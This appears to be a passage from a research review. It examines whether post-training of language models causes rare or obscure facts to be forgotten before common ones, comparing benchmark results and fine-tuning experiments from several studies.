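Han also used DPO to train the short-answer model to hold back when it lacked evidence. On 637 unrelated Korean prompts, the share of answers containing text in other scripts then rose from 4.9% to 20.7%, entirely because of Chinese fragments. The scoring software also discarded 416 of this model's multiple-choice answers as unreadable, although 146 of them named an option, because it missed letters with Korean characters attached. A recall test that requires an exact match in Korean could easily count errors like these as forgotten facts. An English version of the test would not have this problem.

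Neither of the behaviours Han meant to measure requires a model to recall facts about Korea, and the training was in Korean. The results therefore don't show whether mainly English post-training makes a model lose Korean facts sooner than English ones. Even a clear answer for Korean might not hold for a language such as Wolof, because Korean has far more text online than most languages. To test this directly, researchers would need to ask a model about the same local facts in English and in the local language, before and after post-training, and have speakers of that language check the answers. If the model still answered correctly in English but no longer did in Wolof, it would have kept the fact but lost the ability to recall it in Wolof.

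## Recall tests sorted by how popular the facts are

PopQA comes closer to testing rare facts than most benchmarks that developers report, because it asks open questions about mostly obscure subjects. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used it in *Tülu 3* to compare assistants that share a base model. They post-trained Llama 3.1, a family of open base models from Meta, and published the data, the code and a copy of the model after each stage. Their 8-billion-parameter assistant answered 29.1% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 20.2% for Meta's own assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta's assistant did better on MMLU, with 71.2% against 68.2%.

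The two assistants had the same pretraining, so the nine-point gap between them, or roughly 1,250 questions, must come from their post-training. A good MMLU score also doesn't guarantee good recall of obscure facts. Of the six assistants of about this size that Lambert and colleagues compared, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had the highest MMLU score (76.6%) and the lowest PopQA score (18.1%), though it comes from a different base model.

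It is much less clear that Meta's post-training erased anything. Even if both assistants knew the same facts, Meta's would score this much lower if it abstained or used the wrong format on three in ten of the questions it could answer. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their tables to models that repeated themselves or ignored the format of the worked examples in the prompt, and this PopQA score could be one of them. But the two assistants did about equally well (61.5 and 62.6) on DROP, a reading test whose passages contain the answers, so Meta's doesn't seem to have trouble with short answers in general.

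At 70 billion parameters the gap nearly disappears, with 46.4% for Meta's assistant and 46.5% for Tülu 3. At 405 billion it is 2.6 points. Larger models may retain obscure facts better, or they may just follow the prompt better.

SFT alone can produce a gap as large as the one at 8 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues tested four 8-billion-parameter models built from Llama 3.0 or 3.1 with SFT but no preference training. Their PopQA scores ranged from 20.8% to 29.7%. So even if Meta's assistant did lose facts, preference training was not necessarily the cause.

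Nemotron, which Nvidia made by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further, is a more worrying case. The extra training raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, from 33.4% to 66.1%. Its PopQA score fell from 46.4% to 36.4%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. This is what we would expect if rare facts were lost first. But Nemotron's score also fell by 8.2 points on DROP, which gives the model a passage containing the answers, so a good part of the PopQA drop may come from how Nemotron words its answers.

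Lambert and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of safety data, repeating SFT at 8 billion parameters without the safety examples, which made up about 12% of the prompts. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but PopQA accuracy barely changed, from 29.3% to 29.5%. Including the safety examples therefore reduced recall of obscure facts very little overall, at least at this size and stage. The data included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to stop the model from refusing too much. A dataset built with less care might reduce recall more.

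### Recall after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI, which led the work on Tülu 3, used nearly the same recipe for OLMo 2, a family of models whose pretraining text is public. In both families, SFT comes first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on maths problems and on instructions that a program can check. These are the PopQA scores after each stage, with the change in MMLU alongside:

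| Model | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | Final (%) | MMLU, SFT to final (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | +2.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | +4.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | +2.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 | +3.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 | +0.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 35.4 | 36.4 | 37.5 | +1.2 |

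MMLU scores rose in all seven models between SFT and the end of training, while PopQA scores fell in five. But most of the PopQA changes are tiny. Only Tülu 3 70B lost more than 0.4 points during DPO, and 0.4 points is about one standard error on a test of some 14,000 questions.

Tülu 3 70B lost 2.3 points during DPO, a net loss of about one in twenty of its correct answers. That drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it could be due to random variation between training runs. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 70B model with different random seeds, its average score across all their tests varied by up to 2.6 points. Tülu 3 405B lost only 0.3 points during DPO, and OLMo 2 32B gained 1.0.

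The preference data was probably less harmful to factual recall than most. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated the responses partly on truthfulness, and some of the responses came from early versions of the model being trained. In theory, both features should protect recall, because a judge that detects errors rewards correct answers, and using the model's own responses weakens the squeezing effect. Human raters with no time to check facts could produce a different result.

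The final training stage changed PopQA scores by between −0.3 and +1.1 points. Its maths problems and formatting exercises are very unlikely to have taught OLMo 2 32B anything about obscure people, so the 1.1-point gain probably comes from better retrieval of facts the model already knew or from tidier answers.

A PopQA total is still an average over popularity, so even Tülu 3 8B's unchanged score during DPO could hide a loss on the less popular questions. The table also starts after SFT, so any facts that the models lost during SFT are already missing from its first column. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) fills part of that gap. It gives PopQA scores for three base models and for versions of them after separate training runs meant to improve factual recall:

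| Model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 22.3 |

PopQA scores rose in all nine runs. Some of the training may have taught the models facts covered by PopQA, but it seems more likely that the base models already stored many of the answers and failed to give them in a form that earned credit. A base model's PopQA score is therefore a poor measure of the knowledge it could lose in training. The training helped much less on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose to be hard for language models. With reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 6 points on TriviaQA and 16 on Natural Questions, another general question set, but fell from 5.4% to 4.7% on SimpleQA. OLMo 2 7B's SimpleQA score rose slightly,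 and Qwen2.5 7B's fell slightly.

Meta's 20.2% is about three points below the base model's score and more than a third below what the same base model scored after reinforcement learning. The two papers may have used different prompts, so the three-point difference is weak evidence. The larger difference is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that Llama 3.1 8B holds many obscure facts that Meta's assistant didn't produce when Lambert and colleagues asked for them.

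### Separating wrong answers from missing ones

A single accuracy figure can't show whether an assistant has become more cautious. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B from successive training stages. It reports that DPO increased both the number of correct claims in the model's answers and the number of refusals.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counts correct, wrong and missing answers separately. Its roughly 18,000 questions were written from templates, using DBpedia (a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia) and databases of films, books and academic work. For each type of subject, it ranks the entries by a proxy for popularity, such as votes, ratings, citations or number of recorded facts, and splits the ranking into three groups with equal total popularity. The head contains the few most popular entries, the torso contains the next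 group, and the tail contains the rest. Over 99.9% of films are in the tail, but each group has about the same number of questions.

The model was prompted to give the shortest possible answer, or "unsure" if it didn't know. ChatGPT then graded each answer as correct or incorrect, and its verdicts matched those of human judges on 98% of a sample of 840.

Four of the models have a base version in the test. Vicuna is LLaMA, an early Meta model, after SFT on conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Falcon-Instruct is Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, after SFT on chat data. The table gives percentages of all questions in each group, and counts empty answers as "unsure":

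| Model | Correct, head | Correct, tail | Unsure, head | Unsure, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 19.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.2 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 14.0 | 4.7 | 31.0 | 25.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 14.5 | 4.8 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 7B | 11.5 | 3.4 | 32.4 | 39.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 16.2 | 4.9 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 16.7 | 4.3 | 52.7 | 60.9 |

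In three of the four pairs, tail accuracy fell by a larger percentage of the base model's accuracy than head accuracy did. For Falcon 7B, the drops were 29% on the tail and 21% on the head. LLaMA 13B was the exception, with drops of 25% on the tail and 36% on the head. All four differences are smaller than two standard errors if we treat the answers as independent, so this is at best weak evidence that SFT reduces recall of rare facts more than recall of popular ones.

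Sun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to greater caution. Vicuna 13B's results are consistent with this, since it correctly answered 6.3% of the tail questions it attempted, almost the same as LLaMA 13B's 6.4%. But if a model declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong, its accuracy on the rest would rise. Falcon 40B's accuracy on the tail questions it attempted did rise after SFT, from 9.5% to 11.0%. Vicuna 13B's did not, so it either said "unsure" roughly at random, or became more cautious and also got worse at answering.

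Vicuna 13B also answered "unsure" more often on popular subjects than on obscure ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models abstain mainly on rare facts. Falcon-Instruct 40B was closer to the expected pattern. It answered "unsure" more often than its base model did, by 12 percentage points on tail questions and 5 on head questions.

The clearest case of right answers turning wrong involves popular subjects. After SFT, Falcon 7B's correct answers to questions about these "head" subjects fell by 3.0 percentage points, while its "unsure" answers rose by only 0.7 points and its wrong answers rose from 53.8% to 56.0%. For the less popular "tail" subjects, "unsure" answers rose by far more than correct answers fell, so that increase alone could explain the drop.

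None of these four pairs tests preference training, and the prompt also strongly affects accuracy on obscure subjects (the tail). Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt with a question of the same type as the one they were asking. With no training, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 38.3% on popular subjects (the head) and from 9.5% to 15.4% on the tail, relative gains of 30% and 62%. A training stage that made ChatGPT respond as if it had the less helpful example would make it look as if rare facts were lost first.

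When a second prompt asked GPT-4 for its best guess instead of inviting it to say "unsure", the share of the most popular film questions it left unanswered fell from 22.9% to 14.6%, and its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68.8%. If the answers it had already given stayed the same, it was right on nearly two thirds of the questions it newly attempted. GPT-4 could therefore recall a fair number of facts about well-known films that it had not given under the first prompt, and a test using only that prompt would have counted them all as missing.

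### Popularity gaps in finished models

GPT-4 answered 40.3% of the head questions in *Head-to-Tail*, which cover popular subjects, and 19.0% of the tail questions, which cover obscure ones, correctly. We would expect a gap like this from pretraining alone, and without the base model's scores we can't tell how post-training changed either score. The base model could have had the same scores and lost nothing. It could also have started at 45% and 38%, then lost about a tenth of its correct answers about popular subjects and half of those about obscure ones. Or it could have started at 60% and 19% and lost only popular facts.

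Comparing PopQA scores between two assistants can mislead when they come from different base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two such assistants from the Allen Institute. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which was trained heavily to reason at length, scores 30.9% on PopQA, while the older OLMo 2 Instruct 32B scores 37.2%. On MMLU, the newer model scores higher, at 86.4% compared with 77.1%. At least some of the PopQA gap probably dates from before post-training, including the training on reasoning, because the newer base model was already slightly worse at open factual questions. It scored 75.3 on Jeopardy questions and 49.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 79.1 and 51.4 for the older base model.

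The effect of popularity also differs between finished models. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as short statements, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support. Coverage (called recall in the paper) is the share of the sources' facts that appear in the model's list. For the popularity test, they split subjects into low, middle and high groups by number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each.

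OpenAI's GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the facts about subjects in the low and middle groups and 47% in the high group, but its precision fell from 69% to 62% as popularity rose. Both measures rose with popularity for the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3.2, coverage from 35% to 47% and precision from 37% to 48%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% of the facts in every group, and its precision hardly changed. If post-training had weakened all the assistants on rare facts in the same way, we might expect more similar trends, but differences in pretraining could easily hide a shared weakness.

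The prompt probably contributed to these patterns, since it gave 50 to 100 facts or more as a possible count for a very popular subject and only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. A model that followed this guidance would write shorter lists about obscure subjects even if it could recall more. Wikidata counts are also a rough proxy for popularity, so the low group may include some subjects that are common in pretraining text.

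How much a model states can vary even when its parameters stay the same. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its coverage rose from 17% to 31%, while its precision fell from 71% to 54%. It returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Longer reasoning may have helped the model retrieve some facts, but it also made the model more likely to answer.

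GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, such as places or events. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that it deliberately abstained, possibly as a result of safety training. That is plausible, since developers have privacy reasons to discourage answers about private individuals. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout also did worst on people, so people may just be a hard category. Comparing GPT-5.4 with its base model could help settle this, but OpenAI has not released the base model.

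None of these tests both follows facts through alignment and sorts them by true pretraining counts. The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 releases make such a test possible because they include the pretraining text, the base models, and checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Mozafari and colleagues have already counted names in the Olmo 3 text, but counting the documents that state each fact is harder.

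Researchers could then ask the base model and each later version the same questions, with the same worked examples, and record whether each answer is right, wrong or missing. For each missed fact, they would also need to check whether the model still encodes it, as Calderon and colleagues do for popular and obscure subjects with their WikiProfile test. Rare facts would require many questions. If the base model can answer 15% of the rarest questions, researchers would need about 6,700 of them to find 1,000 facts that it could lose. A difference between flip rates of 10% and 15% would stand out clearly from sampling noise with 1,000 known facts in each frequency band, but not with 100.

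## Fine-tuning experiments that record which facts are lost

Several research teams have taken material that a model already handled well, trained the model further on something else, and checked what it lost. Because they chose the training data, their experiments give better evidence about causes than comparisons of released models do, but the results conflict. Some suggest that models lose unfamiliar material first, one shows no clear effect of frequency, and one shows that models lose facts with popular answers first. All of the experiments used SFT or further training on ordinary text, and none used preference training.

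### Grading what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, graded facts by how reliably a base model could produce them before any fine-tuning. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions built from Wikidata. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they recorded one answer generated by taking the most likely token at each step and 16 answers sampled at random, which gave 170 answers per question.

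| Grade | Top answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

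A fact counts as highly known only if the model gets it right ten times out of ten. This removes most of the selection bias that arises when researchers count a fact as known after one correct answer. However, the grades measure the model's confidence, not how often the fact appears in its training data.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions with correct answers. Each set came from a single grade, except one that had the natural mix of all four. They tested each copy on other questions at two points. The first was when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. The second was after 50 passes, when it had memorised the whole training set. The table gives the accuracy at both points, in per cent.

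| Training questions | Highly known facts, at peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes | Maybe known facts, at peak | Maybe known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Natural mix | 98.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |

With the natural mix, the model lost about 9% of its accuracy on maybe known facts during the extra passes and less than 3% on highly known ones. This order fits the claim that rare facts are lost first, if rare facts are mostly the ones a model is less sure of. Training only on unknown facts reversed the order, with losses of 31% on maybe known facts and 42% on highly known ones. Training on weakly known facts also reversed it, with losses of 6% and 23%.

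The reversal may not be real, because these are net changes. Nearly all the highly known facts were right at the peak, so few gains could offset the flips from right to wrong. But in the copy trained on unknown facts, 47% of the maybe known answers were wrong at the peak. If the extra passes corrected about one in eight of those, the flip rates for the two grades would be equal. In the copy trained on weakly known facts, they would have to correct about one in four, which is high but possible, since the base model already answered these questions correctly some of the time. In either case, a model can lose even its best-known facts when the training is harsh enough.

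Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much of the damage came from learning new facts. In a series of runs with different mixtures, they fitted

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has fitted so far, and U is the same for unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late and stopping at the peak avoided it. The harm also spread to seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. They note that Meta has since matched the instruction data for Llama 3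 to what the model knew from pretraining.

In another run, half the training questions were unknown to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training did not lower that accuracy. But it answered only 36.3% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for a copy trained on the real answers, so it had stopped answering some questions that it could have got right.

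*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the harm from fine-tuning on unknown examples as factual forgetting. Its experiments leave out the two middle grades of knowledge, so they can't show whether a model loses weakly held facts before strongly held ones.

### How a model learns to ignore the name

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning can reduce factual accuracy even when every fact in it is true and appeared in pretraining. They trained a small model on artificial data in which a few subjects appeared very often and most appeared rarely, then fine-tuned it to answer questions in a new format. Fine-tuning on the most popular subjects gave about 10% better accuracy on other questions than fine-tuning on the least popular. The gap shrank with more pretraining, which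 suggests it came from facts the model had seen only a few times.

Their explanation is that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation either by using what it has stored about that person or by giving a common occupation, such as actor, regardless of the name. If the model has stored little about the person, training on the question mostly strengthens the second method. After enough such questions, the model gives generic answers even about people whose occupations it has stored.

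Ghosal and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. Attention weights determine how much each word of the question contributes to the answer. The *salience* S of a fact is the strength of the stored link between the subject's name and the right answer. The model gets a fact wrong once

attention to the name ≤ d / S,

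where d is a constant. Suppose d is 1, one fact has a salience of 2.5 and another has a salience of 10. The model loses the first when attention to the name drops to 0.4, and the second only when it drops to 0.1. If fine-tuning lowers the attention from 0.5 to 0.3, the model gets only the first fact wrong.

They also prove that salience increases as a fact appears more often in pretraining, so in this simplified model rare facts are lost first. However, the link between name and answer is still in the model's parameters, so restoring the attention would bring the answer back.

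Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the open models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a question set. Training on the better-known half gave higher accuracy by 7% on MMLU, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions, the set that Gekhman and colleagues used. The choice of training facts therefore matters, and a developer who wants a model to answer questions about obscure subjects may do better to fine-tune it on famous ones. However, these figures compare two fine-tuned models with each other and don't count flips from the base model.

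### Familiar text and freshly memorised facts

The largest test of whether models lose unfamiliar material first is in an appendix to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026). They trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, then measured how much worse it had become at predicting the responses in 50,000 examples from its own SFT data. They used the base model's loss on each response to measure unfamiliarity. This loss is high when the base model predicts the text poorly.

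Forgetting rose steadily with this loss. Some responses are also harder for the SFT model, so Feng and colleagues compared responses that the SFT model had predicted about equally well. Among those, the model forgot about four times as much on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. The trend also held within individual sources of SFT data, so differences between sources, such as code and conversation, don't fully explain it.

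But this comparison is weaker evidence about rare facts than it seems. If the SFT model predicts two responses equally well and the base model predicted one of them much worse, SFT must have taught the model more about that one. The chemistry training may have undone some of that learning, in which case the result shows that recent learning is fragile, whether the material is rare or common. The SFT data also includes code, mathematics and chat, so a response may be unfamiliar because of its style, and a model could get worse at predicting its exact wording without losing any fact.

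The main experiments by Feng and colleagues, on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, suggest that a model's current performance poorly predicts what it will retain after further training. The researchers mixed some of the post-training data, such as text about music, into the pretraining of some models but not others. After post-training, both kinds of model were about equally good at predicting music text. After further training on chemistry, the models with early exposure had kept more of that ability. One of the billion-parameter tests, which used instruction data instead of music, showed no noticeable benefit from early exposure. Two facts could likewise have the same margin now but differ in how easily later training makes the model lose them.

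To explain this, Feng and colleagues analyse a simple linear network. With early exposure, the new material gets its own features, which later training on other subjects doesn't change. Without it, the network has to adapt features that other tasks also use, and later training overwrites them. If language models store facts in a similar way, an obscure fact that appeared just often enough in pretraining to get its own features might be quite safe, because post-training would seldom alter them. This is speculative, but the same mechanism could make some rare facts fragile and protect others.

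Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, directly tested whether a model retains newly learned facts. They took Llama 3 8B, a base model, and trained it on 2,000 facts it didn't already know, until it could reproduce all of them. They then trained it on something else and retested it on the original facts. The facts were PopQA questions, TriviaQA questions or pairs of random eight-character strings. The table gives the percentage the model still got right.

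| Memorised material | After training on other facts (average) | After chat, code or mathematics (average) | After chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 13.5 | 38.9 | 66.6 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 58.4 | 48.5 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 57.9 | 67.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail data is the hardest to retain, and later work cites them for this. But their evidence is the random strings, which have no meaning and resemble nothing else the model has learned. Their results for real facts about obscure subjects don't show the same pattern. On average, the model kept the PopQA facts at least as well as the TriviaQA facts. After training on other facts, Mistral 7B kept 82.9% of the PopQA facts and 83.2% of the TriviaQA facts. This isn't an entirely fair test of the claim, because they removed the questions the model could already answer, and the remaining TriviaQA questions were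 probably among the more obscure.

The chat data is the closest of these to what developers use to train assistants, and after training on it the model kept a smaller share of the PopQA facts than of the TriviaQA facts, by 19 percentage points. After training on school mathematics problems, however, it kept 19.0% of the PopQA facts and only 9.4% of the TriviaQA facts. Neither result is strong evidence on its own.

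Chen and colleagues also reduced forgetting by adding random sequences of words to the first stage and general text to the second, without repeating any of the memorised facts. After training on other facts, the model kept 84.9% of the PopQA facts, up from 47.0%, and 53.2% of the random strings, up from 13.5%. Much of the forgetting therefore came from training on a very narrow set of examples. It's unclear how far these results apply to facts from pretraining, which a model learns from varied text over a long period and which are not memorised fully just before the next stage.

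### Forty-three gene terms

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tracked individual facts from pretraining and tested several measures of frequency. The facts came from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that gives each term a numerical code, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". These codes are nearly impossible to guess, so lucky guesses are much less of a problem than with questions about countries or occupations.

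They chose 800 terms and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the codes for half of them. Before training, the model knew only 43 of the 800 codes, 22 in the training half and 21 in the other. Over 20 passes through the training data, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. It may have recovered some of them later, so the lasting losses could be fewer.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a survival model, a method from medical statistics, to estimate a hazard ratio for each factor that might predict these losses. A ratio of 0.5 means that codes with more of the factor go wrong at half the rate, and a ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For the three frequency measures, each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

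| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the training data | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |
| Frequency of the code in biomedical articles | 0.33 | 0.10–1.16 |
| Number of database annotations for the term | 0.62 | 0.27–1.42 |
| Frequency of the term in biomedical articles | 1.04 | 0.60–1.80 |

Only inclusion in the training data had a statistically significant effect. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi conclude that none of the frequency measures predicted which codes the model would lose, but 43 terms are far too few to show that frequency doesn't matter. If the model had lost 70% of the rarer half of the codes and 40% of the more common half, a simple comparison of the halves would have found a significant difference only about half the time. Their survival model had even less chance of detecting an effect of code frequency. Judging by the width of the confidence interval,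 it had an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if that effect cut the rate of loss by more than 80% per standard deviation.

The best estimate is that common codes went wrong at a third of the rate of rarer ones, a large effect in the direction claimed. But the interval runs from a tenfold reduction to a slight increase, so this is weak support at most. The 43 known codes were probably also among the more common of the 800, which would have left few rare ones for comparison.

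Including a fact in the training data has a much clearer effect. Codes that appeared there went wrong about a tenth as often as the others. If an assistant's post-training data mostly mentions famous subjects, it may refresh common facts and leave rare ones unprotected. Rare facts would then be lost first even if they were no more fragile in themselves.

### False facts and popular answers

In their study of FactProp, a graph of 432,562 facts they built, Zhang and colleagues report the opposite of the claim that rare facts are lost first. They used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. In each run, they taught a model a plausible falsehood in place of a fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. The training data consisted of 150 questions and answers that stated the falsehood, 400 about distant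 facts and 100 on other subjects. They trained the models with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters and trains only those, leaving the original ones fixed.

Two facts are neighbours in the graph if they share a person, place or other entity. Zhang and colleagues tested facts one to five steps away from the false one that the model had answered correctly before training. They asked each question in the same words before and after training. An answer is popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. After training, all four models got facts with popular answers wrong more often than facts with rare answers.

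The study measured knowledge loss more directly than most, since it counted flips among known facts. One concern is that teaching a model one falsehood in this way seems to do far more harm than ordinary post-training. Across about 139,000 tests, 36% of the known answers flipped, ranging from 21% for Gemma to 52% for the Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues found flips on only about 7% to 11% of questions when developers turned base models into assistants, although they counted flips as a share of all questions, not just those the model had known.

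The study's definition of popularity is a bigger concern. It is based on the number of facts that share an answer, which has a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how often the answer's name appears in English Wikipedia and 0.24 with page views. Dell Technologies is the answer to at least 15 facts in the graph, but its name appears only once in the 200,000 Wikipedia articles that Zhang and colleagues sampled.

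Guessing could explain some of the result, since a model can give a popular answer such as "the United States" and be right by luck. If learning a falsehood changed the model's default guess, a correct answer would become wrong even though the model never knew the fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which could easily displace a default guess.

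The popular and rare groups may also differ in the kinds of questions they contain, since questions about countries tend to have popular answers and questions about a game's developer tend to have rarer ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future work should compare facts within the same relation. They ruled out confusion between similar names as the main cause, because pairs of entities with very similar names flipped 64% of the time but made up less than 1% of the tests.

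Zhang and colleagues also say that changing a popular fact generally damages other facts more than changing a rare one does, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of runs on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average flip rate was 80.5% after changes to popular facts and 85.1% after changes to rare ones. Each group had only ten target facts, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Anchoring a model to popular facts

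To reduce the damage, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called PopAnchor. It adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the new fact + 0.1 · Σ KL(original model's answers, updated model's answers).

The sum runs over a set of anchor questions with popular answers, drawn from parts of the graph with no connection to the fact being changed. The term penalises the model for answering these questions differently from before. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average flip rates were as follows:

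| Anchor questions | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8 |
| Random | 74.7 |
| With rare answers | 71.6 |
| With popular answers | 68.0 |

Popular anchors worked best, but even with them the model lost more than two thirds of the facts. Rare anchors did better than random ones. The advantage of popular anchors was clearer when Zhang and colleagues taught the same model 100 false facts at once from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts. They tested the model on facts that shared no entities with the false ones, and it lost 89.9% of them without anchors, 86.3% with rare anchors and 72.1% with popular ones.

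The results from another set of changes, MQuAKE-CF, are harder to interpret. Gemma lost 9.3% of the tested facts without anchors, 6.2% with popular anchors, and 35.1% with random anchors, nearly four times the loss without any. This suggests that losses vary a lot between runs, or that a badly chosen anchor set can do harm.

PopAnchor's success is not good evidence that popular facts are the most fragile. The reported rates are averages over all the tested facts, so they don't show whether the method saved facts with popular answers, rare answers, or both. Holding a model to its usual answers about countries and large companies might mainly preserve its default guesses. Zhang and colleagues warn that prioritizing popular facts could leave long-tail knowledge less protected.

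### Can the results be reconciled?

Differences in how the teams measured popularity probably explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi both included a measure based on the answer, but their results point in opposite directions. In the Gene Ontology, each code belongs to one term, so a common code is one that many articles link to that term. In FactProp, a popular answer is one that many different facts share. Anything that makes a model less likely to output "the United States" can flip its answers on thousands of those facts at once, while a change to one gene code doesn't affect the answers for other terms. FactProp may therefore show that shared answers are fragile, and rare facts could be fragile too.

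The type of update also matters. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on well-known facts does the least harm. This is compatible with the finding that changing popular facts does the most, because a model that already gives Paris as the capital of France needs almost no adjustment to learn that answer, but a large one to learn Lyon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models lose rare facts because the training does little to reinforce them, and popular facts because they interfere with learning the new fact. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training a model on true and false facts about the same entities and comparing which of its answers about other facts change.

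The effect of prior confidence is harder to assess because Zhang and colleagues did not match popular and rare facts by margin. If the popular group contained more lucky guesses, its margins would have been smaller, and its higher flip rate would fit the idea that models lose weakly held answers first.

The amount of damage may also matter. The results from Gekhman and colleagues fit the claim when training did little damage, and seem to reverse when it did a lot. Flip rates in FactProp were closer to the heavy-damage case. In the margin model, heavy damage alone would narrow the relative gap between strongly and weakly held facts but not reverse it. The gene terms don't fit this pattern very well, because the model lost more than half of them and the estimates still lean towards common codes being lost less often. With only 43 terms, that may be chance.

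How much of this carries over to preference training depends on where the answers come from. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that methods such as DPO may also introduce new facts, but they left this for future work. The risk seems greatest when people or stronger models write the preferred answers, since those can contain facts the model doesn't know. When the model writes its own candidate answers, they should contain fewer new facts, so learning unknown examples should do less harm. Feng and colleagues also say they did not study preference training or reinforcement learning. Badhe and colleagues name RLHF as a cause of lost rare knowledge, but none of these experiments tests that claim. The experiments are better evidence about SFT, which usually comes before RLHF and trains models on written answers that may include unfamiliar facts. FactProp's deliberate overwriting is probably closer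 to unlearning than to SFT or RLHF.

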